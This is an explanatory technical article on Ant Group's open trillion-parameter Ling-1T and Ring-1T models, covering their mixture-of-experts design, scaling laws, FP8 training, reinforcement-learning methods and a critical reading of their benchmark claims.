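# Ant Group's Ling-1T and Ring-1T: building, testing and reusing open trillion-parameter models

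## The models and the choice of a sparse design

Ling-1T and Ring-1T are large language models with a trillion parameters each. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, released both in October 2025 through inclusionAI, its AI research initiative. Both have open weights, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters and run them. Ling-1T answers directly, while Ring-1T first writes out its reasoning at length.

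Ling-1T and Ring-1T belong to the Ling 2.0 family, which was released over a few weeks. Hugging Face's *Ling-mini-2.0* (2025), a community article, dates the first release, the small Ling-mini-2.0, to 10 September 2025. The hosting vendor SiliconFlow dates the mid-sized Ling-flash-2.0 to 18 September. A preview of Ring-1T was out by 30 September, when TechNode (2025) reported on it. Ant Group (2025) announced Ling-1T on 9 October, and the finished Ring-1T came out the same month. Their successors, Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T, followed in February 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the design comes from *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report that inclusionAI's Ling Team published in late October.

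A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Its average error is called the loss, and a lower loss is better. Mid-training continues this process on a smaller, more selective body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been tuned to follow instructions. Ant tuned the Ling models into non-thinking models, which answer without a separate, marked reasoning passage, and the Ring models into thinking models, which write such a passage before the answer. Ling-1T and Ring-1T share the same trillion-parameter base, so the design choices below apply to both.

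### Experts, routing and the parameter count

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. At a trillion parameters that would cost roughly twenty times as much computation per token as Ling-1T needs. The Ling models are instead mixtures of experts (MoE). Most of the parameters in a language model sit in its feed-forward blocks, one per layer, and an MoE model replaces each of those blocks with many small networks, the experts. A router in each layer picks a few experts for each token and the rest stay idle. Such a model therefore has two sizes, the total it stores and the activated parameters that process any one token. *Every Activation Boosted* gives these figures for the family:

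| Model | Layers (of which dense) | Hidden size | Total parameters | Activated parameters | Activated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 20 (1) | 2,048 | 16B | 1.4B | 8.8% |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 32 (1) | 4,096 | 103B | 6.1B | 5.9% |
| Ling-1T | 80 (4) | 8,192 | 1,000B | 51B | 5.1% |

All three models use MoE layers with 256 routed experts and one shared expert. For each token, the router scores the 256 and picks 8. The shared expert runs for every token and can hold whatever is common to all text. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the routed experts are divided into eight groups, and the router selects four groups before it picks the top 8 experts. The first layer or layers are dense, which saves parameters and, according to the Ling Team, makes the routing more even without losing quality.

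Uneven routing is the standard trouble with MoE models. A router that slightly prefers some experts sends them more tokens, they learn more, and the preference hardens while other experts sit unused. One remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but then the model is optimising for something other than predicting text. Ling 2.0 follows DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese MoE model, and gives each expert a bias that the router adds to its score when choosing. After each step the training software nudges the bias:

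b_i ← b_i + u × (sign(e_i) − mean(sign(e)))

Here b_i is the bias of expert i, u is a small step size (0.001 for most of pre-training), and e_i is the expert's shortfall from an even load, positive if it received too few tokens. Suppose 100 of the 256 experts received too few tokens and 156 received too many. The mean of the signs is then about −0.22, so the bias of each underloaded expert rises by 1.22u and that of each overloaded expert falls by 0.78u. These changes cancel, which keeps the biases centred on zero instead of letting them drift together. Subtracting the mean is a small change to DeepSeek-V3's rule, and the Ling Team credits this change to Liu and colleagues (2025).

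The published dimensions are enough to calculate Ling-1T's parameter count. Each of the 76 MoE layers has 257 experts, and each expert consists of three matrices of 8,192 by 2,048, or about 50 million parameters.

| Part of Ling-1T | Stored | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 76 MoE layers | 983.1B | 34.4B |
| Attention in 80 layers | 12.1B | 12.1B |
| Feed-forward blocks of 4 dense layers | 1.8B | 1.8B |
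| Input and output embeddings | 2.6B | 2.6B |
| Sum | 999.6B | 50.9B |

The attention row covers the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones, and its value depends on the number of key-value heads. *Every Activation Boosted* lists "8, 16, or 32" for the family. If those numbers are in order of model size, Ling-1T would have 32 heads and about 55B activated parameters. The released weights use 8 heads, which gives the correct total.

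The table shows why the technical report's activation ratio is 3.5% while the activated share of the whole model is 5.1%. The ratio counts only experts, of which nine out of 257 are active. (The model card, inclusionAI's *Ling-1T*, gives 1/32, or 3.1%, because it leaves out the shared expert.) The share of the whole model also includes attention, the dense layers and the embeddings, which work on every token and add 16.5B parameters to both the total and the activated count.

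### The scaling laws behind the design

Training several trillion-parameter models and keeping the best would be too expensive. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), also from the Ling Team, instead trained more than 300 smaller models, with up to 28B parameters, and fitted curves to the results. They measured efficiency leverage, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. They counted compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A leverage of 2 means the MoE model needs half as much compute as the dense model.

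To compare the models fairly, the team first searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes at each compute budget. MoE models trained best with larger batches than dense ones, because each expert learns from only part of each batch. At a fixed budget, they also did best with fewer activated parameters and more data.

After that the researchers varied one design choice at a time while holding the computation per token constant. They enlarged the pool of experts without activating more of them, taking the activation ratio from 100% down to 0.8%, and the loss fell all the way. Cutting the experts into smaller pieces, from 64 large ones to 512 small ones, helped up to a point and then hurt. A single shared expert worked better than none, and better than many. The results go into one formula for the leverage EL:

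EL = Â^(α + β·log G + γ·(log G)²), with α = a + d·log C

- **A** is the activation ratio, 3.5% in Ling 2.0. Â is the same ratio after a correction that stops the leverage from growing without limit as A approaches zero. With the fitted values it is very nearly A + 0.016.
- **G** is the granularity, twice the model's hidden size divided by the width of one expert. It comes to 8 in all three Ling 2.0 models.
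- **C** is the training compute in FLOPs.
- The fitted constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

Since Â is smaller than one, leverage grows as the exponent becomes more negative. The β and γ terms determine the best value of G, and d makes leverage grow with compute. Both papers describe d as positive, which must be a slip, because only the negative value in the table of fitted constants makes leverage rise with compute, as it did in the experiments. Neither paper specifies the base of the logarithms. Base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce the published results, with a best granularity of about 11 and a leverage of 7.2 at 10^22 FLOPs for a model with A = 3.1% and G = 12. The "sevenfold" in Ant's announcements comes from this leverage figure.

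Tian and colleagues found that the best granularity was between 8 and 12, which the technical report translates into 8 to 12 activated experts. The Ling Team chose 8 because it trains faster. The choice of 3.5% activation is harder to derive from the law, which predicts better performance as models get sparser. The sparsest setting tested, 0.8%, performed best at every compute budget. But the formula counts only arithmetic. Idle experts still take up memory and have to be placed somewhere in the network of machines. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical FLOPs miss such overheads, and that varying one factor at a time can miss interactions between factors.

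The architecture experiments behind the law stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. *More Ling* (2025), an independent blog post, treats the Ling 2.0 family as a validation of the laws up to about 10^26 FLOPs, which looks too high. The usual estimate of six operations per activated parameter per token puts Ling-1T's pre-training at about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs, and working backwards from its learning rate with the team's own learning-rate law gives almost the same figure. That is still about 20,000 times the largest budget in the experiments. At that scale, the formula predicts a leverage of nearly 13 for Ling-1T's design. The Ling Team claims only 7, and the dense model needed to check which figure is right does not exist.

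For everyday decisions, the team used the same laws to build a test that needs less compute, called the "wind tunnel". To judge a proposed change, engineers train five models between 500M and 8B parameters, using the laws to set each model's data, learning rate and batch size, and compare the loss curve with that of the unmodified design. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that the method predicts final loss to within 0.01. The five runs together use 35% of the compute of the previous standard test, which trained one Ling-mini-2.0 on 400B tokens. More importantly, they show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with compute, which a single run at one size cannot. Engineers need to know this when planning a model a hundred times larger. However, the wind tunnel predicts only loss, which is an imperfect guide to benchmark scores.

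### The training data

All three models were pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens. Mathematics and code made up 32% of the first half and 46% of the second, or about 7.8 trillion tokens in total. The rest was web pages, books and other general text, with multilingual data making up 4% of all tokens. The code came from public repositories in 660 programming languages, along with competition problems and developer discussions. The mathematics included a lot of synthetic material, such as generated questions with worked solutions.

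To check the quality of this data before using it in a large training run, the Ling Team trained models of about 1B parameters on code alone. The team reports that after about 2 trillion tokens, these models matched or beat Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a somewhat larger coding model from Alibaba. Outsiders cannot repeat the test. The European Open Source AI Index lists the pre-training datasets as undisclosed in its *Ling* entry, which covers the later Ling-2.5-1T.

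Mid-training had two steps. The first used 150B tokens to extend the length of text the model can take in at once from 4,000 tokens to 32,000, and a further technique extended it to 128,000. The second used 600B tokens and added chain-of-thought (CoT) data, which is problems with the reasoning written out step by step. Developers often leave this data for later tuning, but the Ling Team put it into the base model because it believed reinforcement learning works better on a model that already reasons in writing. To measure the effect, the team trained versions of each base model with and without the CoT data, and these pairs are very important to the efficiency claim.

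### Testing the sevenfold claim

The best evidence for the law is a matched pair of models that Tian and colleagues trained before the family existed. They trained Ling-mini-beta, a pilot model with 17.5B parameters and 0.85B activated, and a dense 6.1B-parameter model on the same 1 trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but by the end the two losses were about 0.01 apart. The pilot averaged 45.5 across a set of benchmarks against the dense model's 44.0, using less than a seventh of the compute. However, it trailed by 12 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and nearly a third of its overall margin came from one coding test, HumanEval-Plus. The comparison is still a real test of the law because the data were the same and the prediction came before the results. But it covers only one pair at a small scale, and the pilot activated 12 of 384 experts, while the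 final design activates 8 of 256.

The Ling Team says it has confirmed the sevenfold figure again for the released family, but the evidence here is much weaker. *Every Activation Boosted* compares the benchmark scores and parameter counts of the base versions of Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0 with those of Alibaba's dense Qwen3-8B and ByteDance's dense Seed-OSS-36B, respectively. Alibaba and ByteDance each trained on their own data and for their own number of tokens. Efficiency leverage is a ratio of compute at equal loss, and the comparison includes neither total compute nor loss.

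Selected scores for the smallest model show how this affects the conclusion. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition, and MATH is a set of competition-style problems. LiveCodeBench and CodeForces test programming. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, while MMMLU and MultiGSM test knowledge and arithmetic in several languages.

| Test | Ling-mini base without CoT data | Ling-mini base with CoT data | Qwen3-8B base |
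|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.08 | 43.75 | 13.54 |
| MATH | 61.96 | 82.52 | 76.98 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.71 | 34.47 | 14.10 |
| CodeForces | 47.18 | 42.50 | 18.22 |
| MMLU | 74.21 | 74.26 | 78.62 |
| MMMLU | 51.28 | 50.14 | 60.02 |
| MultiGSM | 66.60 | 67.87 | 77.60 |

The two Ling columns have the same architecture. The CoT data alone raises the AIME score from 2 to 44 and turns a 15-point deficit against Qwen3-8B on MATH into a lead of more than 5. These differences are far larger than anything the sparse design might contribute. Ling-mini still trails Qwen3-8B on MMLU and the multilingual tests, where the CoT data made little difference. "Comparable overall" fairly describes the average, but a sparse model and a dense one can have similar averages because one had better mathematics data and the other does better on factual questions.

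Ling-flash-2.0 shows a similar pattern against Seed-OSS-36B. It is well ahead on CodeForces (47.54 to 19.57) but behind on MATH (79.54 to 88.64) and all four multilingual tests. The technical report lists AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench among its benchmarks for base models, but gives results on them only for Ling-mini, where the gain from CoT data was large.

The sevenfold figure leaves out embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. inclusionAI's *Ling-mini-2.0* model card lists 1.43B activated parameters, or 789M without embeddings. The *Ling-flash-2.0* card lists 6.1B for the middle model, or 4.8B without embeddings. The scaling study also excludes embeddings when it defines compute. But excluding them makes a small model with a large vocabulary look more efficient than it is, because the output half of the embeddings requires computation at every token. With embeddings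 included, Qwen3-8B has about 5.6 times the activated parameters of Ling-mini, and Seed-OSS-36B has about 5.9 times those of Ling-flash.

The claim has not been tested directly for Ling-1T. A dense model would need roughly 350B parameters to match it, but the technical report compares it only with two other MoE models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. Ling-1T activates 51B parameters, against 37B for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 32B for Kimi-K2. It scores higher than both on most of the mathematics tests and lower than both on MMLU. Some of the higher scores should be read with caution. DeepSeek-V3.1's base model scores 35.64 on MATH in the Ling Team's internal test system, less than half the score of the far smaller Qwen3-8B. The test gives the model no worked examples to imitate, so such a low score probably reflects how a raw base model formats its answers more than its mathematical ability.

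A sevenfold saving in arithmetic does not make training seven times faster. In inclusionAI's own speed tests on 8 to 32 graphics processors, Ling-mini-2.0 trained between 1.35 and 2.8 times as fast as two dense 8B-parameter models, depending on which dense model it was compared with and on whether Ling-mini also trained its extra layer for predicting a further token ahead. In use, it generates short answers a little over twice as fast as an 8B dense model, and reaches seven times the speed only for long texts. Moving tokens between experts and keeping the processors busy use up the rest of the saving. The Ling Team writes in *Every Activation Boosted* that without engineering work on the training system, so sparse a model has no performance advantage over a dense one.

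## Training Ling-1T and reading its scores

### Training in 8-bit numbers

As part of that engineering work, the Ling Team ran most of Ling-1T's matrix multiplications in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits for each number. Developers usually train language models in BF16, which uses 16. The team's Hopper GPUs (a generation of NVIDIA graphics processors) can multiply FP8 numbers about twice as fast as BF16 numbers, and FP8 numbers need half the memory. But FP8 covers a narrow range and rounds coarsely. In E4M3, the FP8 variant the team chose, the largest value is 448 and the smallest positive value is about 0.002.

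To fit real data into that range, the training software splits each matrix into blocks and gives every block its own scale. For activations (the model's intermediate results) and gradients (which tell the software how to adjust the parameters), a block is a row of 128 values. The 8,192 numbers that represent one token therefore fill 64 blocks. For weights, a block is a square of 128 by 128. A multiplication then takes four steps:

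1. Find the largest value in each block and choose the scale that maps it to 448.
2. Multiply the block by its scale and round every number to the nearest FP8 value.
3. Multiply the FP8 matrices, adding up the products in 32-bit precision.
4. Undo the scaling and return the result in BF16.

Suppose the largest value in a block is 2, so the scale is 224. A small value of 0.001 becomes 0.224, which FP8 rounds to 0.219, an error of about 2%. If an outlier of 1,000 replaces one of the other values, the scale drops to 0.448. Then 0.001 becomes 0.00045, which rounds to zero because it is less than half the smallest positive FP8 value. A value of 0.003 doesn't round to zero, but it becomes 0.0044 when scaled back. Because each block has its own scale, the outlier distorts only the other 127 values in its block, rather than the millions it could distort if the whole matrix shared one scale.

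The Ling Team tracked two kinds of error during training by recomputing operations in higher precision. Underflow is the share of values that turn into zero. Distortion is the cosine similarity between a matrix before conversion and after conversion and back, so despite the name, higher is better and 1 is perfect. The team needs both measures because one large outlier can keep the cosine near 1 while small values turn into zero. On Ling-mini-2.0, errors rose in the last layers when the software calculated gradients for the weights. The team judged this harmless because no other layer uses those gradients, so the errors cannot build up.

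In early experiments the worst outliers appeared in the layer that produces the queries and keys for attention, and they grew with depth. Attention multiplies each token's query by the keys of earlier tokens to set how much it draws on each one. Larger queries and keys give larger products, so the multiplication does not limit their size. The team therefore normalised all queries and keys to a standard size first. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that this reduced errors in every part of the network that used FP8.

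To test the whole method, the team compared FP8 and BF16 training of Ling-1T over 900B tokens. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, with an average gap of about 0.1%, and benchmark scores did not differ significantly. The gap is small by the team's own standard, since its scaling experiments counted any setting within 0.25% of the best loss as near-optimal. But 900B tokens is only about 4% of the full run, so the test cannot rule out a larger gap later in training.

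Ant's other descriptions of this result are more flattering. On the model card, inclusionAI gives the deviation as no more than 0.1% over 1 trillion tokens, which presents an average as a maximum. In a December 2025 conference talk, *Ring-1T, Ring-linear and Ming-Flash-Omni*, Peng, Ren and colleagues called it an accuracy loss below 0.1%, although loss and accuracy are different quantities. The technical report also describes the models as trained "entirely" in FP8, but its method section limits FP8 to most linear layers. The model card's term, "mixed-precision", is more accurate.

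### Keeping 2,016 processors busy

FP8 doubles multiplication speed compared with BF16, but it made Ling-1T's training only about 15% more efficient because the processors spent most of their time on other operations or waiting. Model FLOPs utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations. With FP8 already in use, the Ling Team started at 16.9% on 2,016 Hopper GPUs and reached 31.4%.

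| Change | Utilisation afterwards | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 baseline | 16.9% | – |
| More flexible pipeline | 23.8% | 41% |
| Faster exchange of tokens within a machine | 27.1% | 14% |
| Fused operations | 29.4% | 8% |
| Cheaper recomputation | 31.4% | 7% |

The biggest gain came from the pipeline. Ling-1T is too large for one GPU, so the team divided its layers into 21 stages on different GPUs, and each batch of text passes through the stages in turn. If one stage is slower than the rest, the others sit idle. This is hard to avoid in Ling-1T because its layers need different amounts of computation. Four are dense, and the extra layer that predicts a further token ahead needs about 1.7 times as much computation as an ordinary MoE layer. The team rewrote the scheduler to split this extra layer in two and give each stage a different number of layers.

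The next two changes shortened data transfers between experts on the same machine and combined many small operations into fewer large ones. To save memory, the software discards intermediate results and recalculates them when computing gradients, which normally adds about 25% to the computation. The last change skipped part of that recalculation. For comparison, the engineers also tried a random router, which spreads tokens evenly, and reached 32.8%. Uneven routing was therefore slowing training by only about 4%.

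The Ling Team also tried to hide the time spent moving tokens between experts by having the GPUs compute on another batch during the transfer, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA had done, but it gained little. The technique works best when the experts are spread over many GPUs, but then each GPU holds fewer experts, and every GPU must wait for the one with the most tokens. The early MoE layers routed tokens so unevenly that some GPUs risked running out of memory. The team had to rearrange the pipeline to prevent this, which used up the time the technique was meant to save.

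Hardware failures also slow training. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters, so that training can resume after a crash. Each save takes time, but a longer interval between saves means that a crash loses more work. If a save takes C minutes and there are F failures a day, the best interval in minutes is √(2880 × C / F). The team chose 48 minutes for Ling-1T, after cutting the time per save from 269 seconds to 30. If the team used the 30-second figure in the formula, it expected about 0.6 failures a day.

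### Compute, duration and the European threshold

Ling-1T's pre-training and mid-training together took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 51B parameters × 20.75 trillion tokens). This estimate excludes fine-tuning. It also excludes the comparisons between tokens in attention and the extra prediction layer, which together add less than a tenth.

The Ling Team does not give the length of the run or the exact GPU model. If it used H100-class chips, with a BF16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, then 2,016 of them at 31.4% utilisation would need about 117 days. If the team measured utilisation against the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, the run would take about 59 days. With the H20, a slower Hopper chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, it would take more than a year on either assumption. The technical report mentions only that training cycles typically last "several months",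 which fits the faster chips better. These estimates assume a constant number of GPUs and no interruptions.

Ant's documents also give higher compute figures, but these describe the range that its scaling laws are meant to cover and are not measured totals. The introduction to *Every Activation Boosted* discusses predicting performance at trillion-parameter scale, "beyond 1e25 FLOPs", and the model card mentions 10^25 to 10^26. At the top of that range, Ling-1T would have used about 16 times the compute that its parameters and tokens imply. It would also have reached the 10^26 mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, lists xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025 as the first model it estimates to have passed that mark.

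The difference has legal consequences in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and counts as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open models above the threshold also lose their exemptions from some of the paperwork. Ling-1T, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, is more than a third below the threshold.

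The Act's total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and Ant discloses the compute for neither. But generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token. A model of Ling-1T's size would have to generate some 36 trillion tokens to close the gap between the estimate and the threshold, far more than the whole training set. The total is therefore probably below the threshold, though the Commission can still designate a model below it if its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models. The threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25.

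### Averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training so that the model settles. They must decide in advance when to start lowering it and how fast, and to train for longer they must return to a checkpoint from before the decline. For Ling 2.0, the team raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then kept it constant. Instead of lowering it at the end, they averaged saved checkpoints. They call this method warmup-stable-merge (WSM).

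Averaging works as a substitute because later updates appear in fewer of the checkpoints. Let θ_n be the first checkpoint and g_n, g_{n+1} and so on the updates that follow, so that θ_{n+1} = θ_n − g_n. An average of k + 1 checkpoints with weights c_j that add up to 1 is then

Σ c_j θ_{n+j} = θ_n − Σ w_i g_{n+i−1}, where w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + … + c_k

An equal average of four checkpoints gives each a weight of 1/4. The first update is present in three of them, the second in two and the third in one, so the average is θ_n − ¾g_n − ½g_{n+1} − ¼g_{n+2}, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Other weights give other curves, and the weights c_j = w_j − w_{j+1} imitate any falling schedule w.

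Averaging is not identical to lowering the learning rate, even though the algebra is exact. With a lower rate, each smaller step changes the point from which the next update is calculated, whereas averaging shrinks updates already calculated at full size. An experiment is needed to show which works better.

In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoint averaging on a 16B-parameter Ling-mini. They trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then split the run into two branches for another 400B tokens of higher-quality data. One branch lowered the learning rate, while the other kept it constant and averaged checkpoints saved every 25B tokens. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across the benchmarks, against 62.67 for the best model from the other branch, and an advantage remained after fine-tuning. The amount of training the average covered mattered more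 than the number of checkpoints in it.

The technical report gives the gain as 1 to 2 points. This probably overstates the benefit slightly, because the researchers picked the best model in each branch by its benchmark scores and tried several averaging windows. Averaging would still be preferable if the scores were tied, since it takes almost no compute and lets the main run continue. For the released models, the team averaged the 32 checkpoints from late mid-training with the best validation results.

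### Fine-tuning for direct answers

The base model then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers. The Ling Team wrote these examples in two modes, each with its own system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question). Examples with "detailed think off" contain only a direct answer, while those with "detailed think on" include long reasoning between think tags before the answer. The team calls this Decoupled Fine-Tuning (DFT). To choose a checkpoint for the next stage, the team checked whether each one could solve a problem at least once in many attempts, as a sign of how much it might still improve.

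In that next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and the software reinforces those with higher rewards. Ling-1T started from the direct-answer mode, and the team's Evolutionary Chain-of-Thought (Evo-CoT) method taught it to reason within its answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and an answer with explicit think tags loses 0.5. Some tasks have their own rewards. For example, the software renders the code for a web page and a second model judges the screenshot.

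A further term depends on length:

length reward = α × (0.5 − (l − l_min) / (l_max − l_min))

Here l is the answer's length, and l_min and l_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest answers to the same question. If three correct answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, the expression in brackets is 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5 respectively. A wrong answer can lose points for length but cannot gain any for being short. The team sets α high for easy tasks and low for hard ones. Long answers never earn points for their length, but the penalty is smaller on hard problems, so the model writes more where this helps it get the answer right.

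The team also changed how the software turns rewards into updates. It first compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and divides by the standard deviation, giving the advantage A. It then raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers that of the rest. To keep a single update from going too far, such methods limit the ratio between the new and old probabilities. GRPO, a widely used method, does this for every token, and GSPO does it for the whole answer. Ling's Linguistic-unit Policy Optimization (LPO) does it for each sentence, using the ratio

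r = exp((1/n) × Σ log(p_new / p_old))

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and the sum runs over them. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The software then uses the smaller of r × A and clip(r, 0.97, 1.03) × A, and weights each sentence by its length. Suppose the three tokens of a short sentence in a good answer have ratios of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.96. Their geometric mean is 1.018, which is within the limit, so the whole sentence contributes to the update. With the same limit on each token, the first would contribute nothing further. With one ratio for the whole answer, a thousand tokens could drop out together.

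The reward curves in *Every Activation Boosted* rise more smoothly with LPO than with GRPO or two versions of GSPO, and the team claims gains of around 10% on complex reasoning benchmarks. It published the curves for one model, without repeated runs. For writing and other tasks with no single right answer, the team used Group Arena Reward (GAR). A judge model compares the sampled answers in pairs, and each answer's reward depends on how it does in those comparisons.

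### Ant's own scores

The Ling Team compared the finished Ling-1T with four other models, all set to think little or not at all. Thinking cannot be turned off in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the team limited it to 128 tokens. Ling-1T came first on 23 of the 36 measures. The selection below includes some of its best and worst results.

| Test | Ling-1T | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-K2-0905 | GPT-5-main | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
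|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.42 | 55.21 | 50.16 | 59.43 | 70.10 |
| HMMT 2025 (harder mathematics) | 47.08 | 41.25 | 38.80 | 36.98 | 60.73 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.68 | 48.02 | 48.95 | 48.57 | 45.43 |
| Aider-Edit (changing existing code) | 83.65 | 88.16 | 85.34 | 84.40 | 89.85 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual pattern puzzles) | 43.81 | 14.69 | 22.19 | 14.06 | 18.94 |
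| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 90.80 | 81.60 | 85.50 | 57.30 | 70.20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.98 | 76.23 | 73.93 | 71.31 | 71.81 |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 22.33 | 31.14 | 20.61 | 17.59 | 44.82 |

Ant's headline result, on AIME 2025, is a tie, since the two scores correspond to 21.1 and 21.0 correct answers out of 30. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, Gemini leads by more than 13 points. The Ling Team had also used AIME 2025 to compare LPO with other training methods, so the test was not fully independent of the model's development.

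The lead on ARC-AGI-1 is much larger, with Ling-1T scoring almost twice as high as the next best model. Scale is unlikely to be the main reason, because Ling-flash-2.0, a tenth of the size, scores 24.56 and beats all four larger rivals. On ZebraLogic, even the 16B Ling-mini-2.0 scores 80.20, ahead of both Gemini and GPT-5-main. Something in the family's shared training must help with such puzzles. It could be similar puzzles in the undisclosed data or the habit of working through a problem in the answer, but the published results do not show which.

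Ling-1T does less well on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge or on following someone else's code. It comes last on Aider-Edit and scores half as much as Gemini on MedXpertQA. On the model card, inclusionAI acknowledges limited ability in tool use and long conversations, as well as occasional "role confusion". Some of the scores are also hard to compare with other published results, because the team used a language model to mark Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, instead of the usual rule-based marking.

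The answer lengths raise a different problem with the comparison. Zhang (2025), writing for TMTPost, reported that Gemini used more than 5,000 tokens per AIME question on average and that Ling-1T used fewer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so nearly all of those tokens must be spent on working out the solution. The 128-token limit applied to Gemini's separate thinking passage, and Gemini evidently reasoned in its answer instead. Ling-1T's training encouraged it to do the same, since it penalized think tags but not reasoning in the answer. DeepLearning.AI's *All About Ant Group's Ling-1T, an Open, Non-Reasoning Model* similarly describes a model that can take reasoning steps "as part of its immediate response".

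"Non-thinking" therefore describes the format of a model's answers. The model may still reason in them, and they may be long and take a lot of compute. A fairer comparison would give every model the same total number of tokens. The team's chart of AIME accuracy against average answer length partly accounts for differences in length, and it shows Ling-1T matching Gemini's accuracy with shorter answers. These comparisons date from autumn 2025, when the newest rival models in the table were weeks old.

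## Training Ring-1T to reason and checking its scores

The Ling Team trained Ring-1T from the same base model as Ling-1T. The team's technical report on Ring-1T, *Every Step Evolves* (2025), divides the training into three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on long chain-of-thought examples. Mathematics makes up 46% of them, science and engineering 26%, and code 20%. The team removed examples that overlapped with benchmarks but checked only for exact matches, so reworded benchmark questions could have stayed in.

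The second stage is reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic problems whose answers software can check. At each step the model receives 480 prompts and writes eight rollouts (complete answers) for each, with up to 65,536 tokens per rollout. That makes 3,840 rollouts and at most about 250 million tokens per step. The team rewrote multiple-choice science questions as open-ended ones, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

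The third stage uses human preferences to improve writing, instruction following and safety. It is much smaller, with 80 prompts per step, eight answers to each prompt and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

### Two programs, two probabilities

The second stage was harder because two different programs run the same model. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the rollouts. A training engine then recalculates the probability of every token and updates the parameters. The two engines round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The update rule assumes that the rollouts came from exactly the model it is adjusting, which is not quite true.

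In an MoE model, a rounding difference can also change which experts process a token. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have almost the same score, the two engines may choose different ones and so run the token through different parameters. Zhao, Liu and colleagues at Ant (2025) compared two MoE models with a dense one and found larger gaps in the MoE models. The gaps also spread more widely towards the end of long answers, where each token builds on the calculations for all the earlier ones.

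*Every Step Evolves* includes a theorem about how this gap grows. Let δ_t be the gap at step t, measured as the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the engines. Then

δ_{t+1} ≥ (1 + ημ/2) × δ_t, provided that δ_t ≥ 2κ/η

where μ is the step size and η and κ are constants. If ημ/2 were 0.01, the gap would double in about 70 steps. The theorem has four conditions:

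- The gap changes smoothly as the parameters change.
- The size of each update has a limit.
- The correct part of an update can change the gap only by a limited amount.
- The part of the update that comes from the mismatch pushes the gap upwards, at least in proportion to its current size.

The last condition nearly assumes the conclusion. The theorem shows how fast the gap grows if the mismatch reinforces itself, but not that this happens in a real model. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the team trained Ring-mini-2.0, the thinking version of the smallest model, with ordinary GRPO, and the reward collapsed after 180 to 200 steps.

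### IcePop

The team's remedy, IcePop, leaves out the tokens on which the engines disagree most. For each token the software calculates the ratio

k = p_train / p_infer

and multiplies the token's contribution to the update by k if k lies between 0.5 and 5, and by zero otherwise. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.40 and the training engine gives it 0.36. The ratio is 0.9, so IcePop keeps the token and reduces its weight slightly. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.2 and the token contributes nothing. It stays in the text of the rollout, and the other tokens still count.

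IcePop drops only one or two tokens in a thousand, but these tend to be tokens where the model was unsure what to write next, so some of the discarded information could have been useful. The limits also have to be set carefully, because a range of 0.5 to 2 made training unstable straight away.

The main rival method, truncated importance sampling (TIS), keeps the tokens with large disagreements but limits their weight. Both methods prevented the collapse throughout a 600-step test on Ring-mini-2.0. On AIME 2025, IcePop improved the starting score of 63% "by over 14%" and finished a relative 6% ahead of TIS. Its final score was about 72% if the 14% is also relative, or about 77% if it means percentage points.

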